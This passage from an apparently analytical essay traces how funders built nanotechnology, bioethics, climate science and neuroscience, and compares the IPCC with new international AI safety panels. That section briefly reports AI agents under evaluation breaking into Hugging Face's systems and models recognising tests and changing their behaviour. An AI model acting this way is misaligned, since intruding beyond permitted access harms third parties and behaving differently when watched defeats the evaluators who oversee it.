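Drexler and his opponents explained his exclusion differently. In a 2004 article, "Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding", Drexler wrote that researchers had used the exciting vision to get money for unrelated work, then rejected it because they feared that public worry about its dangers would threaten their budgets. Some evidence supports this. Clinton's speech recalled Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one, and Smalley clearly worried about public fear. Smalley's own explanation was that assemblers could not work, so money spent on them would be wasted.

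Muehlhauser suggests that the advocates made their position worse by seeking publicity before they had done much technical work and by being dismissive of chemistry. Drexler's popular book did come out before his technical one, though he had published a short technical paper in 1981. Chemists also wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought Drexler's supporters large grants. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much any of this mattered, because doubts about whether assemblers are possible might alone explain the field's slow growth. Snodin and Kinniment classify Drexler's version of the field, which they call atomically precise manufacturing, as "never established".

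### What a theorem could do

Shor and Drexler both described machines that nobody could build. Shor's critics had to accept his proof and could object only to the engineering. Landauer's objection was precise enough for other researchers to answer it with more mathematics. Drexler had calculations, but he and the chemists did not agree on what would show that an assembler was possible.

A theorem alone was not enough. Simon had also found a problem on which quantum computers would beat ordinary ones, but the problem was contrived, and a leading conference rejected his paper before another published it. Shor's result mattered outside the field because it threatened codes that the NSA had a duty to protect. The agency had the money, and it couldn't responsibly wait until someone else had built a quantum computer. Drexler had warned of much greater dangers, but no agency had a clear duty to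 investigate them, and without a proof officials could easily dismiss his warning.

Quantum researchers could also show outsiders measurable progress, starting with one gate and then moving on to more qubits with lower error rates. People who wanted to build assemblers had fewer convincing steps to show. Physicists at IBM had spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, but they moved the atoms one by one across a cold surface, which was still far from building a machine that could manufacture things.

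Roco's initiative shows that a vision can raise a lot of money without a theorem to support it. Its first budget was several times federal spending on quantum information at the time, which stayed below $120 million a year through 2003, according to Williams's chart. The agencies could spend that much because they paid people who already had instruments and results, and whose work would be useful even if nobody ever built an assembler.

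A small part of nanotechnology did get closer to Drexler's original idea. The chemist Ned Seeman spent about twenty years learning to build shapes out of DNA. The results were impressive but had no practical use. By the early 2000s the tools were good enough for other groups to make walking molecules and folded DNA structures, and many joined the field. Snodin and Kinniment partly credit the new federal money, which arrived when Seeman already had a method others could learn.

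## How did bioethics win authority over medicine?

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, such as when doctors may stop treating a patient or what researchers must tell the people they experiment on. Its founders had no proof like Shor's and no equipment to share. In the early 1960s, American doctors mostly settled such questions among themselves. By the early 1990s, hospitals needed a way to handle ethical problems to keep their accreditation, and medical students were learning principles that two scholars at Georgetown University had set out in the 1970s.

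Foundations paid for much of the early work at little cost. They were also lucky that doctors' organizations had offered almost no guidance on bioethical questions for decades and that the government suddenly needed advice.

### Doctors defend their ground

Around 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, invented a permanent shunt that let kidney patients use a dialysis machine repeatedly. His hospital opened 17 outpatient places, far fewer than patients needed. He appointed a committee of mostly lay people, including a minister, a banker and a housewife, to choose among the candidates. Its criteria included income, marital status and "future potential", and critics named it the God Committee. Aulisio (2016) points out in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* that doctors could tell who needed dialysis but couldn't use medical science to decide who should get it.

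More such cases followed. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher exposed abuses in medical experiments, and in 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart. In 1972 a newspaper revealed that the US Public Health Service had deceived Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, for 40 years to see how untreated syphilis progressed.

Senator Walter Mondale had proposed a national commission on such questions in 1968. Most of the scientists at his hearings thought it unnecessary or wanted doctors to run it, according to histories quoted by Open Philanthropy. Barnard told Mondale he was "seeing ghosts where there are no ghosts" and compared surgeons to generals, who don't ask the public where to attack. Barnard's teacher Owen Wangensteen could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help. "The fellow who holds the apple can peel it best," he said. Mondale complained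 that he only wanted "a measly little study commission" and kept reintroducing the proposal.

### Two centers and what they cost

By then the outsiders were getting organized. In 1969 the philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center, near New York. Its early money came from two individual donors, John D. Rockefeller III and Elizabeth Dollard, and from the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Rockefeller advised the founders to stay out of universities. The center's first major project was on brain death, a practical question for transplant surgeons, who needed to know when they could remove an organ.

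The founders of the Hastings Center expected to have four or five staff and a budget under $500,000 a year. By the end of the 1970s, the center had 15 staff and an annual budget of nearly $1 million. It held summer workshops that gave many people their first systematic introduction to bioethics, and it published the *Hastings Center Report*, which became the field's leading journal.

The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown in July 1971 with $1.35 million from the Kennedy Foundation. It took the opposite view of universities, and *Bioethics Centers*, an encyclopedia article, reports that it set up faculty chairs and a degree program with Georgetown's philosophy department. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. It also built a large library and edited an encyclopedia and a bibliography of the field, so that officials and judges could ask the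 institute what had been written about a question.

Muehlhauser estimates that all this cost $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He gives no breakdown, but the known sums make the figure plausible. If Hastings's budget rose steadily from almost nothing in 1969 to nearly $1 million in 1979, it spent about $5 million over the decade. The Kennedy gift adds $1.35 million, and programs at Harvard and Wisconsin, a society, and a summer institute for philosophers would have added more. Nobody can check the total properly. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who wrote a history of the field, knew of no research comparing its funding sources over time.

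### Ready when the government asked

In 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which worked until 1978. Mondale, whose interest had much to do with its creation, had been one of the first fellows at Hastings. The commission's best-known product, the Belmont Report, rests on three principles:

| Principle | What it asks of researchers |
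|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protect those who can't |
| Beneficence | Keep the risks low and make sure the likely benefits justify them |
| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits fairly, instead of experimenting on whoever is poor or easy to find |

The Belmont Report's main author was Tom Beauchamp, a Georgetown philosopher who had taken an office, paid for in part by a foundation, at the Kennedy Institute in 1973 or 1974. In 1975 Beauchamp and James Childress, also at the institute, began writing *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became the field's main textbook. It has four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence and justice. Beauchamp joined the commission's staff in December 1976, and his only major task there was to write the report, the government's statement of research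 ethics. Most accounts treat the book as an expansion of the report, but Beauchamp says he wrote them at the same time and each influenced the other.

The courts also needed help. In 1975, 21-year-old Karen Quinlan fell into a persistent vegetative state after a drug overdose. Her parents asked the hospital to take her off a respirator. The doctors refused because they considered it euthanasia, as did the American Medical Association (AMA). In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court sided with the parents and suggested that ethics committees advise on such cases, apparently in part because it feared that many more would come to court.

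The court took the idea from an article the physician Karen Teel had published the year before. According to *Institutional Ethics Committees* (Heitman, 1995), the judges misread Teel and thought ethics committees were already common in hospitals. The judges also wanted the committees mainly to assess a patient's chances of recovery, which is a medical question. Hastings held a conference in 1977 on what these committees should do.

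A second body, usually called the President's Commission, reported in 1983 on decisions to stop life-sustaining treatment. It thought courts were too slow, expensive and public for these decisions, and it printed a model law for setting up ethics committees. Aulisio says the commission endorsed the committees, but Heitman says it wanted further study before anyone recommended them generally.

Hospitals then gained their own reason to want ethics committees. In 1983 the Reagan administration's "Baby Doe" rules treated withholding care from severely impaired newborns as discrimination. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Hospital Association fought the rules and proposed local ethics committees instead. Many of the doctors who had resented outside ethicists in 1968 now had to choose between a committee in their own hospital and a federal investigator.

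### How quickly did it spread?

Required medical ethics courses and hospital ethics committees did become more common, but the changes were smaller or slower than Robert Baker's figures suggest. Baker, a historian of medical ethics whom Muehlhauser relies on, reports that no American medical school required a course in medical ethics in 1972 and that 84% did by 1984. He also reports that the share of hospitals with ethics committees rose from 4.3% in a 1983 survey to 60% in 1985.

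*Bioethics Education* reports that the 84% were schools with "some form of human values curricula" in the first two years, which need not mean a required ethics course. It also describes a survey in 1974. *Teaching Ethics in the Health Care Setting Part I* gives figures for 1982, and *Ethics education in US allopathic medical schools* reports a much later survey. Together with Baker's figure for 1972, they show a slower rise:

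| Survey | Schools with a required course or other required teaching in medical ethics |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 0 of 94 |
| 1974 | 6 of 107 |
| 1982 | 38 of 127 |
| 2022 | 54 of 61 |

The surveys used different questions, and only 39% of schools answered the last survey. Still, about 30% of schools required an ethics course ten years after the first survey. In 1974, 97 of the 107 schools said they already taught ethics in some form.

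The committee figures come from two different surveys. The 4.3% covers only hospitals with more than 200 beds, and Aulisio cites the same survey as finding committees in 1% of all hospitals. The 60% comes from a series in which 26% of the hospitals that replied in 1983 already had committees, so the share a little more than doubled in two years.

Even 60% may be too high, since hospitals with a committee were probably more willing to answer questions about one. In 1989, 29 of 114 Virginia hospitals had an ethics committee, compared with 55 of 63 in Maryland, which had required them by law since 1987. The law may not be the only reason for the difference, since 14 of 18 hospitals in the District of Columbia had one too. But the last big rise came after the Joint Commission, the private body that accredits American hospitals, began requiring some "mechanism" for ethical issues in 1992. By the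 end of that decade, over 90% of hospitals had a committee.

### Baker's vacuum

Baker's explanation for the rise of bioethics starts with the American Medical Association (AMA), which adopted a detailed code of ethics in 1847. Its leaders later used the code to persecute rival healers, while leaving state and local societies to decide questions such as whether to admit Black physicians. Members revolted, and a 1903 revision reduced the code to "standards by which a physician may determine the propriety of his conduct", which the AMA left each doctor to interpret for the next seventy years. When dialysis and respirators raised new questions, the AMA had no authoritative answers or textbooks to offer, so legislators and judges looked elsewhere.

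His main evidence comes from Europe. European doctors had the same machines and faced the same moral problems, but their medical societies had never given up the subject. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients, so it didn't need a God Committee to choose who got treatment. Both countries had bioethicists, but they had much less influence.

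This comparison is the best available test of whether bioethics won authority because of the vacuum or because of its funding, and it favors the vacuum. New technology can't explain the difference, since both Europe and America had it. But Baker doesn't compare how much European and American patrons spent on bioethics, so Europe may have lacked an equivalent of the Hastings Center as well as a vacuum. The countries also differed in other ways. A national health service that controls its own budget can ration treatment without telling anyone, whereas an American family could take a hospital to court and get a public ruling.

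The dates also suggest that the vacuum is not a complete explanation. It opened in 1903, and nobody filled it for sixty years. Something else had to happen around 1970, when the new machines, the scandals and the grants all arrived. Fox and Swazey think it highly likely that bioethics "would have been stillborn" without foundation and government money. Muehlhauser makes a weaker claim, guessing that the field would have grown more slowly.

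The historian James Mohr finds Baker's argument largely persuasive, but his review, *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, raises two other problems. He finds it unclear whom Baker includes in "the American medical profession", and he wants evidence that formal codes ever changed what ordinary doctors did. If codes rarely did, the 1903 revision can't have made much difference to patients' care. It could still have left the AMA with little to say to Congress in the 1970s, which is what Baker's argument needs.

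Mohr also highlights Baker's point that the bioethicists' answers "worked" for medicine. A definition of brain death let transplants continue, and signed consent gave doctors and hospitals some legal cover. In the later *Making Modern Medical Ethics*, Baker (2024) gives more credit to people outside the centers and tells the story through dissenters, bureaucrats and whistleblowers who challenged the medical establishment.

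Outsiders could probably win authority over medical ethics because doctors had done so little work on it. The surgeons of 1968 claimed the subject as their own, but they saw little in it to study, so they had nothing to offer when someone asked for advice. Funding explains why the people at the bioethics centers won that authority. After Tuskegee the government would have wanted advice even if Hastings had not existed. But without the centers, the National Commission would have had fewer people to hire who had spent years on the subject, and medical schools would have had a harder time finding a textbook.

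### A fixed share of the genome budget

The first bioethicists had to persuade one patron after another to fund them, but the Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of human DNA, gave their successors guaranteed funding. At a press conference in October 1988, James Watson, the new head of the genome office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said part of its budget should go to the social and ethical problems the research would raise. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues," he said. The proposal surprised people, and some disliked it.

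The result was the program on Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications, known as ELSI. NIH first set aside 3% of its genome budget for the program, then 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, set aside about 3%. Because the ethics budget was a share of the science budget, it grew as the science budget grew, and nobody had to argue for it again each year. By 1994 the NIH program had spent almost $20 million, which matches the high end of Muehlhauser's estimate of what it cost to found the whole field of bioethics, though inflation had made ELSI's dollars worth less.

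Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, credit the program with helping ELSI research grow into a global field, and NIH was still funding it nearly twenty years after the genome project ended. Researchers worked on consent forms for large genetic studies, the privacy of genetic data, and whether to tell volunteers what their DNA had revealed. They also argued for laws against genetic discrimination, and in 2008 Congress passed one covering health insurers and employers.

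Critics complained early on that the program studied genetics without steering it. The program was supposed to understand the implications of the project and to develop "initial policy options". In its sixth year, a review by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) declared that it had met both goals. Others were less sure. Hanna's (1995) *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* has the subtitle "A Missed Opportunity?", and the ELSI Evaluation Committee's *Report of the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* recommended that a separate advisory committee, in the office of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, develop public policy on genetics.

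The committee's advice suggests a problem with the program's design. A grant program inside a science agency can pay for a good study of insurance, but it has no power over insurers and little over the scientists. Ethicists who worked with the scientists often joined a project after its leaders had designed it, and much of the money arrived when a technology was nearly ready for patients. Some ELSI researchers now want to start during the earliest design work and to lead projects themselves.

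In the program's defense, most of the harm people feared in 1990 would come from how employers and insurers used genetic tests, and reading the genome in a different order would not have prevented it. The complaint is stronger when a technology's design is itself the danger. A fixed share guarantees that somebody will study such a danger, but gives them no right to delay the work.

### "A friendly force within medicine"

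Critics argue that bioethics depends on the institutions it is supposed to judge, a criticism also made of AI safety's ties to AI companies. The clearest example is the genome program, where funding for bioethics researchers rises and falls with the budget of the science they examine. Hospital ethics committees are another example, since some let only physicians ask for advice. Heitman found that most patients and families knew nothing about these committees, even where they were well established. The median hospital handles about three ethics consultations a year.

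Callahan became one of the field's sharpest critics. *Strategic Ambiguity* (Schütz, 2023) compares his 1973 essay "Bioethics as a Discipline" with his later regrets. In the essay, he advised bioethicists to start from the problems that doctors and scientists believed they had, even though these people would often be wrong about the real issue. He also asked for shared principles that could settle cases quickly. Bioethics came to do both, but Callahan later wrote that America accepted it partly because it had "proved itself to be a friendly force within medicine". He complained that the four principles cut off larger questions about what medicine is for, and that the field had drifted toward tasks like improving consent forms. The larger questions, he said, were harder to fund.

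Schütz thinks Callahan's own strategy partly caused this outcome. Ethicists who wanted doctors to listen had to be useful to them, which left less time for questions that doctors hadn't asked. A foundation official told Fox and Swazey in 1999 that foundations avoided subjects such as assisted suicide because press attention might "cause problems".

The historian David Rothman found that most physicians who spoke on the record, including the whistleblowers, were deeply troubled by their loss of authority at the bedside. His evidence makes it hard to dismiss bioethics as a servant of the doctors. Tom Koch, another critic, accuses bioethicists of almost the opposite fault, of pushing aside an older medical ethic and judging clinical choices from too far away. Both complaints can be partly right, because bioethicists took decisions away from individual doctors while making life easier for the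 hospitals that employed them.

Independence would also have been hard to pay for. Hastings had avoided belonging to a university, but it still needed grants, and Callahan recalled that none of the big foundations kept up regular support for bioethics after the 1980s. Between 1995 and 1998, only about 5% of the thousand largest American foundations made any grants for bioethics. The field still had jobs, because by then most medical schools were on their way to having a chair in the subject and accredited hospitals needed people to advise them on it.

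## How was climate science built into a coordinated global field?

Climate scientists built a much larger field than bioethicists did, but with few dedicated posts like the university chairs and permanent hospital jobs that bioethicists won. *Climate Science as a Profession* (2025), part of Spencer Weart's online history for the American Institute of Physics, explains that the field never developed the usual features of a new discipline, such as departments and a scientific society. Meteorologists, oceanographers and geologists mostly stayed in their existing disciplines. They became one enterprise because they needed each other's data, and later the same computer models.

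Governments paid for nearly all of climate science. In the 1950s their reasons were mostly military, and hardly anyone was trying to build a field. Deliberate efforts to build one began in the late 1960s and mainly helped existing specialties work together. The result was a scientific consensus on global warming that has held up well, but governments took decades to start acting on it. The field's best-known institution, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), has since become the usual model for international scientific panels on AI.

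### Measurements from the Cold War

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius suggested in 1896 that people could warm the Earth by adding carbon dioxide to the air. Weart's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* finds that scientists learned almost nothing of value about this for more than half a century afterward. Most climatologists compiled regional weather statistics for farmers and engineers, and assumed that the climate of the past would continue. In the 1950s, firms planning dams in central Africa asked climatologists how big a flood to expect. The firms started building, and had a "fifty-year flood" in each of the next three years.

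During the Second World War, Carl-Gustaf Rossby's meteorology department at the University of Chicago trained some 1,700 people in one-year courses. Afterwards the US Navy and Air Force kept employing many hundreds of meteorologists because they needed forecasts for operations around the world and a way to track fallout from nuclear bombs. Some of the researchers they supported talked of changing the climate on purpose, perhaps as a weapon. Live Science's *The History of Climate Change Science* also lists the Office of Naval Research, an early patron of computing, as a generous funder of many sciences, some of which happened to help climate research.

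Cold War rivalry was also one reason governments funded the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when thousands of scientists from many countries made measurements to an agreed plan. Its committees brought together people from about a dozen fields who seldom read the same journals. Charles Keeling, a young chemist, used some of the money to measure carbon dioxide in Antarctica and on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, far from the cities and forests that had distorted earlier readings. By 1960 he had found that the level was rising every year. It rose from about 315 parts per million then to 375 by 2002.

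Agencies were less willing to fund Keeling's work once it looked routine, and a budget cut interrupted the Mauna Loa readings in 1964. But the record became more valuable the longer it ran, so a funder who wanted a new discovery from every three-year grant would have ended it much too early.

Compiling temperature records required cooperation on a larger scale. Since the late nineteenth century, meteorologists had negotiated standards to make readings from different countries comparable. According to AIP, an engineer named Guy Callendar used these records to work out that the world had warmed by almost half a degree Celsius between 1890 and 1935. From 1960, American weather satellites, which drew on military rocket research, began to fill in the large gaps in coverage over the oceans.

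No instrument measures global temperature directly. Cities grow up around weather stations, which can raise their readings, and satellites record radiation, which software must convert into temperature. Researchers use different models to adjust and combine measurements, reconstruct past weather, and simulate the climate. Edwards (2011), in *A Vast Machine*, calls the constant reworking of old records "infrastructural inversion". The figures converge on a sharp warming trend but never become final, because someone can always find more data or improve the adjustments. Edwards warns that people who want to stoke controversy can misrepresent these revisions as evidence of ignorance.

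### One question for every model

Governments had reason to pay for better weather forecasts, and climate researchers benefited. In October 1967 the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions launched the Global Atmospheric Research Program, then the largest international program in the history of the atmospheric sciences. It ran until 1982 and aimed to improve forecasts and study climate change, largely by collecting observations worldwide and developing better computer models.

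A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. A weather forecast simulates only a few days, but simulating decades also requires knowledge of ocean currents, ice, dust and forests, and no single discipline could supply all of it. AIP credits the demands of computing, more than anything else, with getting the separate groups to talk to each other.

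In the late 1970s, scientists at the University of Wisconsin conceived the Cooperative Holocene Mapping Project, in which modelers tried to simulate ancient climates while other researchers reconstructed them from fossil pollen and similar evidence. Whenever the results disagreed, one group or the other had to improve its work. Eventually the two groups' results matched well for a warm period 8,000 years ago.

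In 1979 the White House science office asked for an independent check on the growing claims about carbon dioxide. Nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days in July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and consulted one another over the following weeks. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), their report, assessed only how well scientists could predict the climate if they already knew how much carbon dioxide would be in the air. It did not address how much fuel people would burn.

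The group estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would most probably warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. It had results from only two modeling teams. Syukuro Manabe's models gave about 2°C and James Hansen's about 4°C, and the group allowed another half a degree at each end. This method was rough, but the IPCC gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in 2013, and narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021.

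Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, so the estimate works for other increases too:

eventual warming = *S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀)

Here *S* is the warming from one doubling, *C*₀ is the original concentration and *C* is the new one. A rise from 280 parts per million, the preindustrial level, to 420 is about 0.58 of a doubling. If *S* is 3°C, that much carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by about 1.8°C. If *S* is 1.5°C or 4.5°C, the warming would be about 0.9°C or 2.6°C. Because *S* is a single number, modelers could all compare their results, and officials could understand what the modelers disagreed about.

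The oceans heat up slowly, so observable warming would be delayed. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

Also in 1979, over 300 experts from more than 50 countries met in Geneva and called for a separate climate program. This led to the World Climate Research Programme, which the International Science Council describes as the successor to the atmospheric program of 1967. The new programme's task was to find out how predictable the climate was and how much people were changing it.

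In 1995 the World Climate Research Programme started the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which rival groups run the same experiments. Coupled models link the atmosphere to the ocean. In one standard experiment, every group raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year, which doubles it after about 70 years. If each group chose its own rate, nobody could tell whether two models disagreed about the climate or had started from different assumptions. The groups put their results in a shared archive in a common format, so outsiders can study them.

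This resembles DARPA's speech recognition contests, except that DARPA could score entries against correct transcripts. Nobody has the correct answer for the climate of 2100, so modelers can test their work only against the past. The project therefore names no winner, and researchers use the spread between models as a guide to uncertainty. The guide is rough because many groups share methods and even code, so their models can all have the same errors.

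### How the IPCC reaches agreement

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its authors assess existing research, and the IPCC does none of its own. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains how they make these assessments. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) describes the IPCC's reports as relevant to policy without prescribing any.

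Governments help decide what a report should cover and, along with scientific organizations, nominate experts. A bureau of experts then picks authors for their expertise and for a balance of disciplines, countries and institutions. The authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it. Outside experts and governments review the drafts. The authors discuss disagreements at repeated meetings rather than voting. If they still disagree, they describe a finding's uncertainty in standard terms, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

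Each full report runs to thousands of pages, so the authors also write a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates review the summary line by line with the authors and must agree on every sentence. They can ask for clearer wording or a different emphasis, and sometimes get a sentence removed, but the authors can refuse any change that the full report doesn't support. The main benefit is political, because a government that has approved a finding can't easily dismiss it in later negotiations as the opinion of foreign scientists.

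The drawbacks of the IPCC process are delay and caution. A full cycle takes five to seven years. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that the need for consensus had let governments press for conservative estimates, and that IPCC reports had tended to understate the pace of change. Governments are only part of the reason, since AIP cites studies in which climate scientists themselves avoided worst cases and statements that critics might call alarmist.

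The IPCC also changed how scientists worked. At the start of each cycle, its experts identified gaps in knowledge, which influenced what researchers studied next. Its reports relied almost entirely on peer-reviewed papers, so teams hurried to publish before the deadline. The physical science part of the 2007 report alone had 157 authors and about 600 reviewers.

By 2000 researchers were publishing about 7,000 papers a year on climate change, up from fewer than 100 in 1975. Well over a thousand researchers worked on it full time, including people who studied its effects, and governments were spending perhaps $3–4 billion a year. The IPCC didn't cause all of this growth, which had started long before 1988. Its clearer contribution was to give people from many specialties a regular reason to meet and settle what they could say with confidence.

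### Consensus without large cuts

By 1980 nearly all experts thought dangerous warming was at least a serious possibility. By 2001 the IPCC had concluded that people were probably causing unprecedented warming, and about 97% of the experts who published on the subject agreed. But the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

The Kyoto agreement of 1997 set binding limits only for developed countries, and the United States stayed out. In 2015 nearly every government pledged in Paris to limit its emissions, and governments strengthened these pledges in 2021. AIP credits the IPCC's findings with driving the Paris agreement but considers the pledges far too small. A patron who had set out to build a scientific field would have succeeded by 2001, but emissions had still not fallen.

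Organized opposition grew along with the field. Around 1990 a group of prominent scientists, including a few senior climate researchers, publicly denied that people were causing any warming. Many of them took money from fossil fuel companies or from groups that opposed regulation, though AIP thinks their conservative beliefs were sincere. Through the 1990s other scientists took their objections seriously, and some led to useful research, but one after another the objections proved wrong. By 2010 the doubters had almost stopped publishing scientific work.

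Opponents of climate science didn't need scientific success to influence politics. They accused researchers of fraud and sued to obtain their private messages, and some scientists received death threats. Supporters set up a legal defense fund for the researchers. Frickel and Gross's theory of scientific movements is mostly about winning over colleagues, which climate scientists had largely done by then. More papers could do little to persuade companies whose profits depended on fossil fuels, or politicians who opposed regulation on principle.

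### Panels for AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Commission on Frontier AI" modeled on the IPCC and on similar bodies for biodiversity and the ozone layer. Later that year, governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Both differ from the IPCC in important ways:

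| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports | Every five to seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with shorter briefs |
| Writers | Hundreds of experts, whom governments and organizations nominate | A team of over 30 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts from all regions |
| Governments' part | Help set the scope, review drafts and approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Meant to have no influence over the content |

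The second *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks from the most advanced systems, leaving subjects such as bias and copyright to others. They found that safety testing before release had become less reliable because models had got better at telling tests from real use. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late. Suomi gave much the same warning about waiting on climate change in 1979, though in that case governments could ignore it for decades because the oceans delayed the warming.

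The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on July 1, 2026. The *Preliminary Report* warns that current safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. In September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. The next full report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

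Supporters of the climate model argue that countries must broadly agree on the facts about a danger before they can agree on what to do about it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity. They recommend several AI reports by different contributors, so that countries with different priorities will take part. AI now has two such reports, but they are less independent of each other than they could be because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the panel behind the other.

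Bommasani argues that although researchers produce evidence about AI and the *International AI Safety Report* summarizes it, nobody in 2025 had a process for turning that evidence into agreement among scientists. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to try some of the IPCC's methods. The conference has the people, with over 16,000 attending in 2024, but it depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS could manage this conflict of interest as it manages those in paper review. That seems optimistic, since an unfavorable consensus could hurt the sponsors far more than a rejected paper.

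The most obvious difference between AI and climate change is the pace of AI. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's estimate that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, complexity would grow three to eight times between yearly reports and at least a thousandfold over a six-year IPCC cycle. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. By December, the best agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Although "often" is a weaker standard than "reliably", the February figure was clearly out of date by then.

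Both AI bodies have responded by publishing more often. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) describes two short updates that Bengio's team issued within six weeks. The team can also use work that has not been peer-reviewed, relying on its own judgment of quality. But the UN panel's quicker briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Charney's group is a better precedent for fast assessments than the IPCC, because it answered one narrow question in a few weeks. It could do so only because modelers had already spent years on the problem.

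AI also has no agreed measure like global temperature. The doubling time measures what AI can do, and a more capable system isn't necessarily more dangerous. Meteorologists spent decades agreeing on how to measure temperature, so a young field shouldn't expect to have an equivalent yet. Unlike the atmosphere, some AI models can tell when they are being tested and may change their behavior, and more work on standards may not solve that problem.

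AI researchers also have less independent access to evidence than climate scientists had. Keeling could take his measurements with a good instrument on a mountain, and although fossil fuel companies paid some of climate science's critics, scientists could still make their own measurements. AI companies control the most advanced models and much of the data on how people use them, so researchers often need the cooperation of the companies they are assessing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the reviewers of the 2026 safety report, and four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Their knowledge is useful, but their participation gives the industry a larger role in the assessment than oil companies had in climate science.

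In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. The panel's report does attribute harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", so the omission isn't complete. But governments often copy official definitions into their policies, and a definition that leaves out developers could make them harder to hold responsible.

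Governments also argued over how much influence they should have on the UN panel. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, negotiated for a group of 134 developing countries that wanted some say over how the panel worked. Richer countries strongly opposed any route for government influence. The resulting panel is freer than the IPCC to publish findings that governments dislike, but governments can also ignore those findings more easily because they never had to approve them. That may matter less than it appears, since governments approved the IPCC's summaries line by line for decades while emissions kept rising.

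## How well did funders join several disciplines into cognitive science and neuroscience?

Climate scientists mostly kept their old disciplines and learned to work together, whereas the founders of neuroscience and of cognitive science each hoped to merge several disciplines into a new one. Neuroscience is the study of the brain and nervous system, from single molecules to behavior. Cognitive science is the study of how minds, and perhaps machines, perceive, remember, reason and use language.

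The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American funder of science, supported both fields in the 1970s. Neuroscience now has a huge society, its own graduate programs and steady government funding. Cognitive science also has a society, a journal and degree programs, but psychologists dominate the research. Sloan's methods probably explain little of this difference. Neuroscientists studied the same organ, and a rich government agency kept funding them after Sloan stopped. Cognitive scientists had no comparable shared subject or long-term funder.

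### Schmitt's meetings

In the 1950s, people who studied the nervous system usually belonged to another discipline, such as anatomy, physiology, biochemistry or psychology. Francis Schmitt, a biologist at MIT, thought this separation was holding the work back. He had already combined disciplines in the 1930s, when his physical studies of proteins and cells helped define biophysics. In 1962 he started the Neurosciences Research Program (NRP), which brought these specialists together with mathematicians and computer scientists. It resembled the earlier Macy conferences on cybernetics, a subject Schmitt had read about widely.

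The program had a core of 36 associates, all eminent scientists. It held six three-day "Work Sessions" a year (Cohen, *George Adelman, noted neuroscience editor, dies at 89*). At each one, the leaders of a new line of brain research presented their latest results and discussed theories that might unify them. The staff published bulletins based on the sessions for people who had not attended. The program also ran much longer summer study programs that surveyed the whole field. The book from the second of these, *The neurosciences* (Schmitt, Quarton and colleagues, 1970), is 1,068 pages long.

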